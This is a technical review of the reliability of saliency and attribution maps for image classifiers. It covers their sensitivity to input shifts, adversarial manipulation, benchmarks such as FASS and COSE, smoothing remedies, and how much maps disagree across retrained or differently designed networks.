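Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, began with a change that cannot matter. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. If a unit in the first layer computes $w^\top x + b$ and every image shifts by a constant $m$, then replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ cancels the shift:

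$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b$$

The two networks give the same output and have the same gradients for every digit. Gradient maps and guided backpropagation passed this test, but gradient times input failed. It gives no importance to pixels with the value 0, which are the black background in the first network and the white strokes in the second.

Integrated Gradients also failed when the baseline was zero, because zero means black for one network and white for the other. The maps agreed when the baseline was black for both networks. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkered pattern instead of a constant brightness, and the pattern showed up in the maps even with a black baseline. Shifting the baseline by the same pattern would have cancelled the effect. SmoothGrad did not help, because it averages a method's maps over noisy copies of the image, which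 keeps that method's response to the shift.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a general measure. With $E(x)$ for the heatmap of image $x$, they look for the nearby image whose map differs most relative to the distance between the images:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

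The stability of an explanation can be measured by estimating its local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the explanation can change near a given image. Adding random noise to an image of a digit barely moved the class probability but dramatically changed the LIME and occlusion maps. In a photograph of a bull mastiff, an almost invisible change moved the probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 and produced a very different gradient map.

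The measure is hard to interpret for LIME because two runs give different explanations even for the same image, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance between images gives a very large ratio. Doubling all of a method's scores also doubles the ratio, so comparing methods requires putting their maps on a common scale.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This overlap was still well above the roughly 2% expected by chance, and the overall shape of the maps changed little, so random noise mainly undermines claims about individual pixels.

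Changes chosen by a computer distorted the maps far more. On a photograph of a truck, they moved the highlighted area to a cloud above it, while the label stayed the same. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made the map of a dog photograph closely resemble the map of a cat photograph. This worked with six methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, and the network's outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain such a change by accident, so we can learn little about everyday noise from these experiments. They matter when someone has a motive to mislead the person reading the map, because a correct label and a sensible-looking heatmap do not rule out tampering.

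### Why the map can change when the score does not

The gradient at an image is at right angles to the surface formed by all images with the same score, just as the steepest way uphill on a hiking map is at right angles to the contour line. Moving along this surface leaves the score unchanged, but the gradient changes direction wherever the surface bends. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and the gradient changes abruptly at each crease.

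Two pixels are enough to show this. Let the score be the brighter of the two, $S = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network can compute as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$:

| First pixel | Second pixel | Score | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.501 | (1, 0) |
| 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | (0, 1) |

A change of 0.001 in each pixel moves all the importance from one pixel to the other.

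Dombrowski and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem by replacing each ReLU with a rounded version, $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which gets closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ increases. Let $n(p)$ be the gradient at image $p$, rescaled to length 1. For two nearby images $p$ and $q$ with the same score,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta C\, d(p,q)$$

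Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that area, $d(p,q)$ is the distance between the images measured along the surface, and $C$ depends on the weights. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable gradient map. Because high curvature allows instability without guaranteeing it, the experiments are needed to show that real maps do change. Similar images can also have different maps because the distance between them along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight-line distance.

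A small change $\delta$ to the image changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a classifier that is a weighted sum of pixels, $H$ is zero and the gradient map never changes. For other classifiers, Ghorbani and colleagues show that the effects of tiny changes in many pixels can add up, so gradient maps tend to be more fragile for larger images.

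They also insist that the gradient map correctly describes the network's response at both images in these cases, and that the network itself behaves differently at the two. Whether that is good enough depends on the map's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer tracing a fault may want to see every passing influence, while someone who wants to learn about what the photographs show needs the features the classifier uses consistently across similar images. For the second purpose, they argue, a map may even need to be more stable than the model.

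### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

In April 2026 Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar published the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), a benchmark that alters images in ways a camera or a website might. It rotates them by 15 degrees, shifts them sideways by 20 pixels, makes them 1.5 times as bright, adds random noise or applies strong JPEG compression. The benchmark compares the maps from before and after a change only if the network's top class stays the same. This rule is sensible because a faithful map may well change when the decision does.

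They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients at randomly sampled points. The networks were ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and ViT-B/16, and the roughly 70,000 images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. The composite score is the average of SSIM, the rank correlation $\rho$ rescaled as $(\rho+1)/2$, and the overlap of the 100 highest values. These are the results for ImageNet, with the rank correlations converted back to their usual scale:

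| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Top-100 overlap | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order was the same on the other two collections, and Grad-CAM came first in all 12 combinations of network and collection. The rescaling makes the other methods look better than they are. It changes the rank correlation of two unrelated maps from 0 to 0.5, so the 0.603 that the paper reports for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a weak correlation of 0.21.

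More seriously, the benchmark compares the maps without undoing the rotation or shift. Rotating an image by 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. If a heatmap correctly follows a small object there, the highlighted spots in the two maps may not overlap. A method that always highlighted the middle of the frame would get a perfect score. Rotation and shift had an average composite score of 0.497, compared with 0.557 for brightness and noise. The lack of realignment could account for the whole gap, from which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that geometric changes destabilise explanations more.

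Grad-CAM's low resolution also gives it an advantage. On the standard convolutional networks, its map starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering a block 32 pixels wide, so the more than 150,000 values in the rank correlation all come from 49 numbers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small disturbances. Averaging the Integrated Gradients scores over blocks of the same size before comparing them would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from resolution. LIME is at a disadvantage because its random sampling can lower its score even if the image does not change.

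The filter also removed most of the data for all five changes, and about 99% or more of it for three of them:

| Change | Average share of pairs with the same top class |
|---|---|
| Noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
| Brightness | 0.8% |
| Shift | 0.1% |

The comparison between geometric changes and the rest is therefore mostly between rotation and noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge. Part of the reason may be that two of the collections did not suit the networks. CIFAR-10's tiny pictures had to be enlarged sevenfold, and the networks still chose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For COCO, each network had a new final layer with 80 outputs that had not been trained, so its decisions were close to arbitrary.

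Several of the published figures also contradict each other:

- Grad-CAM's ImageNet average is 0.722, but the paper gives 0.790 as its lowest score on any of the four networks. An average cannot be lower than all its parts.
- The paper says that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs kept their top class. Even if every change had reached the highest share reported for it on any network and collection, the average would be only about 41%.
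- The smallest group of retained pairs supposedly contained 553. But at most 0.6% of pairs survived the shift, which is 240 pairs out of ImageNet's 40,000 images.

Grad-CAM's lead is so large that it may well remain if these numbers were corrected. But the exact scores are not a sound basis for choosing a method. A high score also would not show that a map is faithful, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out.

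### Letting the map move with the object

An earlier benchmark, *COSE* (Daroya, Sun and Maji, 2023), avoids the alignment problem by undoing the flip, rotation or shift on the second map before comparing it with the first. If an object moves to the left, a map that moves with it gets a perfect score. *COSE* also trains its networks on images altered in these ways, so the changes are familiar to the networks.

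COSE combines two averages. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is the average of $1 - \mathrm{SSIM}$ when the prediction changes, either because the image changed or because the map came from an earlier stage of training. The final score is the harmonic mean,

$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

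A map that never changes has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

Grad-CAM again came first among seven methods, but with a much smaller lead. It scored 64.7% overall, compared with 61.3% for Integrated Gradients, 60.1% for LIME and 57.9% for SmoothGrad. After realignment, the size of a rotation or shift hardly affected the results, while stronger changes in colour, contrast or blur lowered consistency. This supports the suspicion that FASS overstates the damage from geometric changes.

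Grad-CAM did poorly on a collection of 200 bird species, scoring 44% with a ResNet-50, compared with 60% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to its broad highlights, which can cover the whole bird when the species differ only in small details. These coarse highlights make Grad-CAM stable, but they also hide some of the differences a user might want to see.

COSE also has weaknesses. A method scores higher on it for any difference between maps when the label changes, even though similar classes can share the same evidence. And as with the randomisation tests, a method would score about the same if the high and low values in all its maps were swapped.

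### Smoothing the map or the network

If sharp bends in the surface are the cause, smoothing them should help, and SmoothGrad does this by averaging. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a SmoothGrad map is at most $G/2\sigma$, where $G$ is the network's largest gradient and $\sigma$ is the noise strength. Doubling the noise therefore halves the limit on how fast the map can change. The same limit holds for a variant of LIME that adds noise to pixels instead of hiding superpixels.

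Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLUs with softplus units only while computing the map, which leaves the predictions unchanged. They prove that, for a network with one layer, this is equivalent to averaging the maps of infinitely many noisy copies of the image. The softplus method needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Both methods largely restored the original maps of tampered images, and smoothed maps were considerably harder to manipulate directly. In the two-pixel example, softplus with $\beta = 1$ turns the maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) into almost exactly (0.5, 0.5).

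The other option, for a classifier that is not yet in use, is to train a smoother network. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) does this with a penalty during training. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, use adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to cause as much error as possible within a small limit. They then add a block that blurs the feature maps after an early layer. Their theoretical argument covers a single-layer model $f(x) = h(w^\top x)$, for which the change in the gradient map is at most

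$$\lVert \nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x) \rVert \le \sup_z |h''(z)|\; \lVert w\rVert^2\; \lVert x' - x\rVert$$

The bound shows why lower curvature and smaller weights should help, but not that adversarial training produces them in a deep network. In experiments on clothing pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes), adversarial training did make the maps more similar under noise, and blurring the feature maps increased the similarity further. The cost in ordinary accuracy was high:

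| Training | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 70.8% |
| Adversarial with blurred feature maps | 80.3% | 80.8% | 66.6% |

A second stability measure got worse. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the network's raw class scores, so lower is better. For gradient maps of the clothing pictures, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 with adversarial training, then fell to 11.8 with blurring. In the paper's main results, blurring always reversed some, but not all, of the increase. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in explanation quality. But adversarial training is designed to keep a network's outputs steady, which makes the denominator smaller, so the ratio can rise even if the maps change no more than before.

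Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network was which. The students rated two statements from 1 to 5:

| Training | The map gives enough information | I trust the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurred feature maps | 3.33 | 3.14 |

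When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the blurred network easiest to understand, and some praised such maps for matching the object better. This is good evidence that the maps are more plausible, but no evidence that the extra trust was justified, since the students gave it to networks that make about twice as many errors on ordinary pictures. The adversarially trained networks do resist deliberate tampering far better, but the students could not tell that from a heatmap.

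### Whether a smoother map is a truer one

The most stable map possible is the same for every image. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore measure stability together with a form of faithfulness. Their infidelity score checks how well a map predicts the effect of changing the image. If $I$ is a random amount to subtract from the image, then

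$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

and lower is better. The two-pixel classifier shows how smoothing can improve this score. Start from brightness 0.501 and 0.500 and change one pixel at a time by 0.1:

| Change | True effect on the score | Predicted by the gradient map (1, 0) | Predicted by the smoothed map (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel brighter | +0.100 | +0.100 | +0.050 |
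| First pixel darker | −0.001 | −0.100 | −0.050 |
| Second pixel brighter | +0.099 | 0 | +0.050 |
| Second pixel darker | 0 | 0 | −0.050 |

The smoothed map is never exactly right, but its mean squared error is half that of the gradient map. For changes of 0.0005, however, the gradient map is exact and the smoothed map is always wrong. Which map is more accurate therefore depends on the size of the change to the image.

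Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, which are easier to meet when the maps vary much more between nearby images than the network's responses do. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad cut the largest change in the gradient map from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, it made gradient times input much more stable but barely more faithful. The largest change roughly halved, from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24.

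*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, notes that smoothing a map by averaging over a region can also drastically reduce its faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) introduces another method, which uses statistical tests to remove unstable features from a map. This method slightly lowered the faithfulness of some maps on standard measures and raised it on new measures that the same paper proposes. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user regards the network's unstable responses as noise or as part of its behaviour.

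Yeh and colleagues also tested whether smoother maps help people. They trained two classifiers on pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at heatmaps and said which half the classifier was using, so guessing would be right half the time. They were right 47% of the time with gradient maps and 50% with SmoothGrad, even though SmoothGrad had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with a map designed to predict the effect of removing either half of the picture.

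## Retraining the model or changing its architecture

Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order, so training the same design twice produces two different networks. They often reach almost the same accuracy, yet their heatmaps for the same image can differ. Either the heatmap method is unreliable, or the networks use different parts of the image. Most retraining studies measure only how much the heatmaps differ, which is not enough to determine which of these is the cause.

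### Training the same design twice

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate, which is the share of units that training switches off at random. To compare two networks, they made heatmaps of the same test images with both and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell which network each map came from. If it is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the consistency of the two networks' explanations is

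$$C = 1 - 2\,\lvert M - 0.5\rvert$$

A consistency of 1 means that the logistic regression can only guess, and 0 means that it is always right. These are the averages for SHAP maps:

| Model | Images | Model's accuracy | Consistency | Maps matched to the right model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 | 97% |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 | 83% |
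| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 | 53% |

The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, is a useful control. Its training problem has a single best solution, so retraining gives nearly the same model, and the SHAP maps of the retrained models were nearly impossible to tell apart. SHAP alone is therefore unlikely to cause the differences between the networks' maps. Watson and colleagues conclude that the networks learn different features.

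However, the consistency measure detects any systematic difference between two networks' maps, no matter how small. Suppose one network's maps always give a certain corner pixel a score of 0 and the other's always give it 0.001. A linear classifier can tell the maps apart every time, even if they are otherwise identical and have a rank correlation close to 1. A consistency of 0 therefore doesn't show that the maps look different or that the networks use different parts of a digit.

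Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measure the size of the difference instead. They divide the training images into five parts and train five networks, each without one of the parts. For every image, they compare the map from the network that never saw it with the maps from the other four. The distance between two maps is $\delta = 1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their rank correlation. Mean generalisability (MeGe) uses the set $S^{=}$ of comparisons in which both networks classified the image correctly:

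$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\Big)^{-1}$$

Identical maps give a MeGe of 1, and an average distance of 0.5 gives 0.67. Relative consistency (ReCo) also uses comparisons in which exactly one network was right. For a threshold $\gamma$, let $P(\gamma)$ be the share of pairs at or below that distance in which both networks were right, and $Q(\gamma)$ the share of pairs above it in which one was wrong. Then

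$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,\big[P(\gamma) + Q(\gamma) - 1\big]$$

ReCo is high if two networks produce similar maps when both are right and different maps when one is wrong. Like the COSE benchmark, it therefore penalises faithful maps if the networks use the same evidence but predict different classes.

Among the methods with published figures, RISE scored highest on 50 ImageNet classes, with 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo. Gradient maps scored 0.40 and 0.20. RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the class probability the model assigns to the masked image. But with the distance described, MeGe cannot fall below 0.5, so the published MeGe values must come from a different distance or scale. Fel and colleagues also warn that multiplying by the input can inflate MeGe, as it inflated some similarity scores in the randomisation tests.

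Damaging the networks by adding noise to the weights or wrong labels to the training data lowered both MeGe and ReCo, but hardly changed a standard faithfulness score, since a map can describe a bad network accurately. MeGe and ReCo therefore depend on the network as well as the method, so *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends them both for choosing a method for a given network and for finding networks with better explanations.

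Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same accuracy as ordinary ones. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can never change by more than its input does. ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for gradient maps and from 0.11 to 0.60 for Integrated Gradients, but only from 0.64 to 0.67 for Grad-CAM. Gradient maps can therefore vary less between training runs than they do in ordinary networks. The result fits the explanation that sharp bends in a network's response make gradients unstable, although it does not show whether the smoother networks also use more similar evidence across training runs.

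### Six networks that predict human judgments

The most detailed comparison within and between designs is Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of image authenticity. They used 1,367 AI-generated pictures, each rated by 25 people, and six networks pretrained on photographs. They froze the networks' weights and trained only a small readout on top of each to predict ratings from its features. They trained ten readouts per network, varying the random starting weights and how the remaining images were split between training and validation.

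They then explained the predictions for 138 test images with three methods. Grad-CAM used the last convolutional layer. LIME used up to 150 superpixels and 1,200 copies, and kept each superpixel visible with a probability of 0.7. Multi-scale occlusion blacked out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averaged the changes in the predicted rating. The table gives the average agreement between maps from the same network with different readouts, along with how well the network predicted the ratings:

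| Network | Correlation with human ratings | Same, with image quality held constant | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM top-5% overlap | LIME correlation | LIME top-5% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
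| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

The authenticity ratings are noisy, so even a perfect model could only reach a correlation of about 0.82. The two VGG networks predicted the ratings about as well as some of the others, but only by tracking image quality, which people rated separately. Their Grad-CAM maps were still among the most repeatable, so an analyst who chose a network for its stable heatmaps could easily have picked one that had learned nothing specific to authenticity.

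Between different architectures, Grad-CAM maps correlated moderately at best and LIME maps weakly. Occlusion maps hardly correlated at all, except between the two VGG networks (0.35). The correlations varied a lot from image to image, and for some images even the occlusion maps of different networks correlated above 0.5.

Random variation between readouts cannot explain the low agreement of the Grad-CAM and LIME maps. For these two methods, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each network's ten maps before comparing networks. If single maps correlate at $r$, the expected correlation between two such averages of $n$ maps is

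$$\frac{n r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

Even for the lowest value in the table, 0.76, this gives 0.97 for ten maps, so networks with the same underlying map should have agreed almost perfectly.

The occlusion result is harder to interpret because the study did not measure how well two readouts of the same network agree. Occlusion takes so long that the study used only one readout per network. If that agreement is also low, we can infer little about the designs from the near-zero correlation between them. Fine-grained maps also correlate less because their pixel noise is not averaged out. Suppose two maps share the same coarse pattern, with a variance of 1, and each has independent pixel noise with a variance of 4. Their correlation is $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. Averaging over blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises the correlation to 0.8. Grad-CAM computes its maps on a coarse grid, so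 they get this increase without a separate averaging step.

The high agreement within designs may come partly from the frozen networks. All ten readouts of a network received the same feature maps, and Grad-CAM only weights these maps and adds them up. If most of them are bright in the same place, many different sets of weights will produce nearly the same picture. Grad-CAM maps made with untrained readouts would show how much of the 0.99 comes from the frozen features. Re Depaolini and Hasson say that their figures describe the stability of the readout, not of the whole network, and that they ran no randomisation tests.

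Before making the maps, they also removed feature maps whose absence reduced the error on the test images. This tuned the networks to the same images used for the maps, and may have raised or lowered the agreement. The LIME maps also vary between runs because each run draws new masks, and the linear model's $R^2$ was only about 0.44 to 0.60. The networks predict a rating rather than a class, so the exact figures may not apply to classifiers.

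Stable maps did not go with accurate predictions either. Images whose maps agreed well between readouts were not predicted significantly better.

### Comparing different designs

In the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, the choice of method affected stability more than the choice of network. But the two interact, so a ranking of networks by stability made with one method may not hold for another. Elangovan and Ting (2026) tested this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, using three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's maps before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training in which the earlier layers can also change. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so that changes of label would not affect the comparison.

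They used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights every cell of a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives each feature map a single weight based on higher-order derivatives. The overlap compares the areas above 20% of the maximum, and the correlation compares the whole maps:

| Network | LayerCAM overlap | LayerCAM correlation | Grad-CAM++ overlap | Grad-CAM++ correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
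| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods. They do not discuss the more striking reversal between the two measures. ResNet50V2 ranks first with both methods when stability is measured by correlation.

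Overlap is hard to interpret here because it depends on how much of the image the highlighted areas cover. Two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. The study gives equally good reasons for any claim about stability to name the method and the similarity measure. The study does not show that the maps should have stayed the same, since fine-tuning improved all three networks and may have changed the evidence they use.

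*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) instead compared network designs on the faithfulness of their heatmaps. The networks recognise defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers, and their heatmaps were scored with a deletion test, in which a lower score is better. One network was a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention, a set of learned weights, to pass information between them. Averaged over three training runs, it scored 0.211, and two convolutional networks scored 0.495 and 0.525.

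This looks like good evidence that transformers are easier to explain, but the networks had different explainers. The transformer's maps came from attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through the layers, and the others came from Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues therefore repeated the test with RISE for every network, and separately with a blur in place of black as the fill value. These results are from one training run each:

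| Network | Usual method, black fill | RISE, black fill | Usual method, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Swin, a transformer with a convolution-like layout | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| ResNet18 with added attention | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.68 |

The gap almost disappears with the same explainer, so most of it came from the heatmap methods. The transformer's advantage also disappears with a blurred fill. However, RISE does not give a fair comparison for every kind of image. On photographs of manufactured products, its scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, and it did worse than Grad-CAM on three of the four networks.

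Rankings of methods also change with the network. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues ranked 11 methods on six measures, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, where Grad-CAM came first. Occlusion came first on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. ViT-Base and CLIP have the same architecture, so their different rankings suggest that the training objective matters too.

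These rankings are less certain than they look. The benchmark used one set of ImageNet weights for each network and did not retrain it, so differences between designs might partly come from differences between training runs. Occlusion's sensitivity to noise was also exactly zero on ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to occlusion's lack of randomness, but something else must explain it, because occlusion is equally deterministic on the other two networks, where it scored 0.47 and 0.49.

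*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compared 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million weights, each trained with three random seeds, and found that larger networks did not consistently produce better heatmaps. The study took as many top-scoring pixels as the object contains and measured what share of them fell on the object. On photographs of pets, Grad-CAM scored 0.37 for ResNet-18 and 0.41 for the much deeper ResNet-101, but 0.32 for the largest transformer.

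The pets cover about 30% of the average picture, so random maps would score about 0.30. Gradient maps scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on all the networks, so the study mostly compares small departures from chance, and a low score may be due to the method as much as the network. The measure also assumes that a good network uses the whole animal. If a larger network uses only the ears, a faithful map may well score lower.

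The scores varied little between seeds, but the maps could still have differed. If one network relies on a cat's left ear and another on its right, both maps can have the same share of their top pixels on the cat.

### Different evidence or an unreliable method

Suppose every training photograph of a dog shows both the dog's head and a lead. One network could learn to recognise the head and another the lead, and both would classify these photographs perfectly. Their faithful heatmaps would have nothing in common. But an unreliable method could also produce the same two maps for two networks that both use the head. Comparing the maps cannot distinguish these cases, because they are identical in both. Covering each region and running both networks can. The table shows how far each network's score falls:

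| Region covered | Different evidence: network 1 | Different evidence: network 2 | Both use the head: network 1 | Both use the head: network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One can turn this into a measure. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be equally large regions that the heatmaps of networks 1 and 2 highlight, and let $F_i(R)$ be the fall in network $i$'s score when something covers region $R$. Each map's advantage on its own network is then

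$$A = \tfrac12\Big[\big(F_1(R_1) - F_1(R_2)\big) + \big(F_2(R_2) - F_2(R_1)\big)\Big]$$

In the example, $A$ is 1 if the networks use different evidence and 0 if both use the head. A clearly positive average over many images shows the differences between the maps reflect real differences between the networks. An average near zero means the maps would explain the networks about as well if they were swapped.

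The test is worth repeating with several fills, because a black patch may confuse one network more than the other. Covering a region may have no effect if each network can use other evidence, in which case the test would have to leave only that region visible. Testing an occlusion map requires a different fill from the one used to make it, since otherwise the test would partly repeat the measurement that produced the map.

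Neither Watson and colleagues nor Re Depaolini and Hasson swapped maps between networks in this way. Watson and colleagues argue that their maps did reasonably well on standard quality measures, so the differences must come from the networks. That conclusion follows only if the measures would have detected a map from the other network, and they found only a weak relationship between the measures and consistency. The chest X-ray networks may well have used different evidence, since two networks that are each right 76% of the time can give different labels to up to 49% of the images. The digit networks are right about 99% of the time, so their labels can differ on up to about 2% of the images, although the networks may still respond differently to altered digits.

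For Re Depaolini and Hasson, the predictions give some indirect evidence of real differences. Averaging the predictions of all 60 readouts raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, from 0.64 for the best single network. Some of this gain comes from cancelling the random errors of individual readouts. If $k$ readouts each correlate at $r$ with the ratings and at $\rho$ with one another, their average should correlate at

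$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}}$$

For the ten readouts of Barlow Twins, with $r = 0.64$ and $\rho = 0.91$, this is about 0.67. The rest of the gain probably comes from combining designs that pick up partly different information. It is therefore plausible that the designs' maps should differ, but this gives no reason to think that the maps show the right differences.

The wafer study contains the clearest case of a method failing. Its two convolutional networks were equally accurate, but Grad-CAM marked the upper left corner of nearly every wafer for ResNet18 and usually a lower corner for DenseNet121. The marked areas had almost no correlation with the defects, and on a wafer with a defect in the centre, an occlusion map of DenseNet121 marked the centre while Grad-CAM marked the lower left. The difference between the Grad-CAM maps is therefore weak evidence that the networks use different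 parts of the wafer. Low resolution may be part of the problem. The images are 64 pixels wide, and standard versions of these networks shrink them to a grid of 2 by 2 cells before the last layers, so Grad-CAM can hardly do more than mark a quadrant.

Several cheaper controls can narrow down the cause before anyone swaps maps:

- **Explain the same network twice.** Any difference comes from the method's own randomness, as with LIME's masks.
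- **Retrain each design several times.** The agreement between designs only means something in comparison with the agreement within them.
- **Use the same method, settings and resolution for every network.** Otherwise, a difference between explainers can look like a difference between networks.
- **Explain the difference between two class scores instead of one raw score.** This removes the part of a gradient map that has no effect on the probabilities. If the maps agree better afterwards, part of the disagreement had nothing to do with the decision.

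How much disagreement between maps matters also depends on what they are used for. An engineer who wants to know why one network made a mistake needs a faithful map of that network, and the cues other networks use are irrelevant. Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to learn which cues people use. For that purpose, disagreement is a serious problem even if every map is faithful, because several networks predict the ratings about equally well, and their predictions don't show which network, if any, uses the same cues as people.

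Similar maps from different networks don't prove that an explanation method is reliable. An edge detector would produce the same map for every network because it uses only the image. Maps can also be similar because the networks share frozen features or the explanations use the same superpixels. Even when the maps are faithful, their agreement may only show that the networks all learned the same shortcut, such as relying on a hospital's tag in X-rays, since the tag is still there when a network is retrained on the same images.

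## Tests with a planted answer

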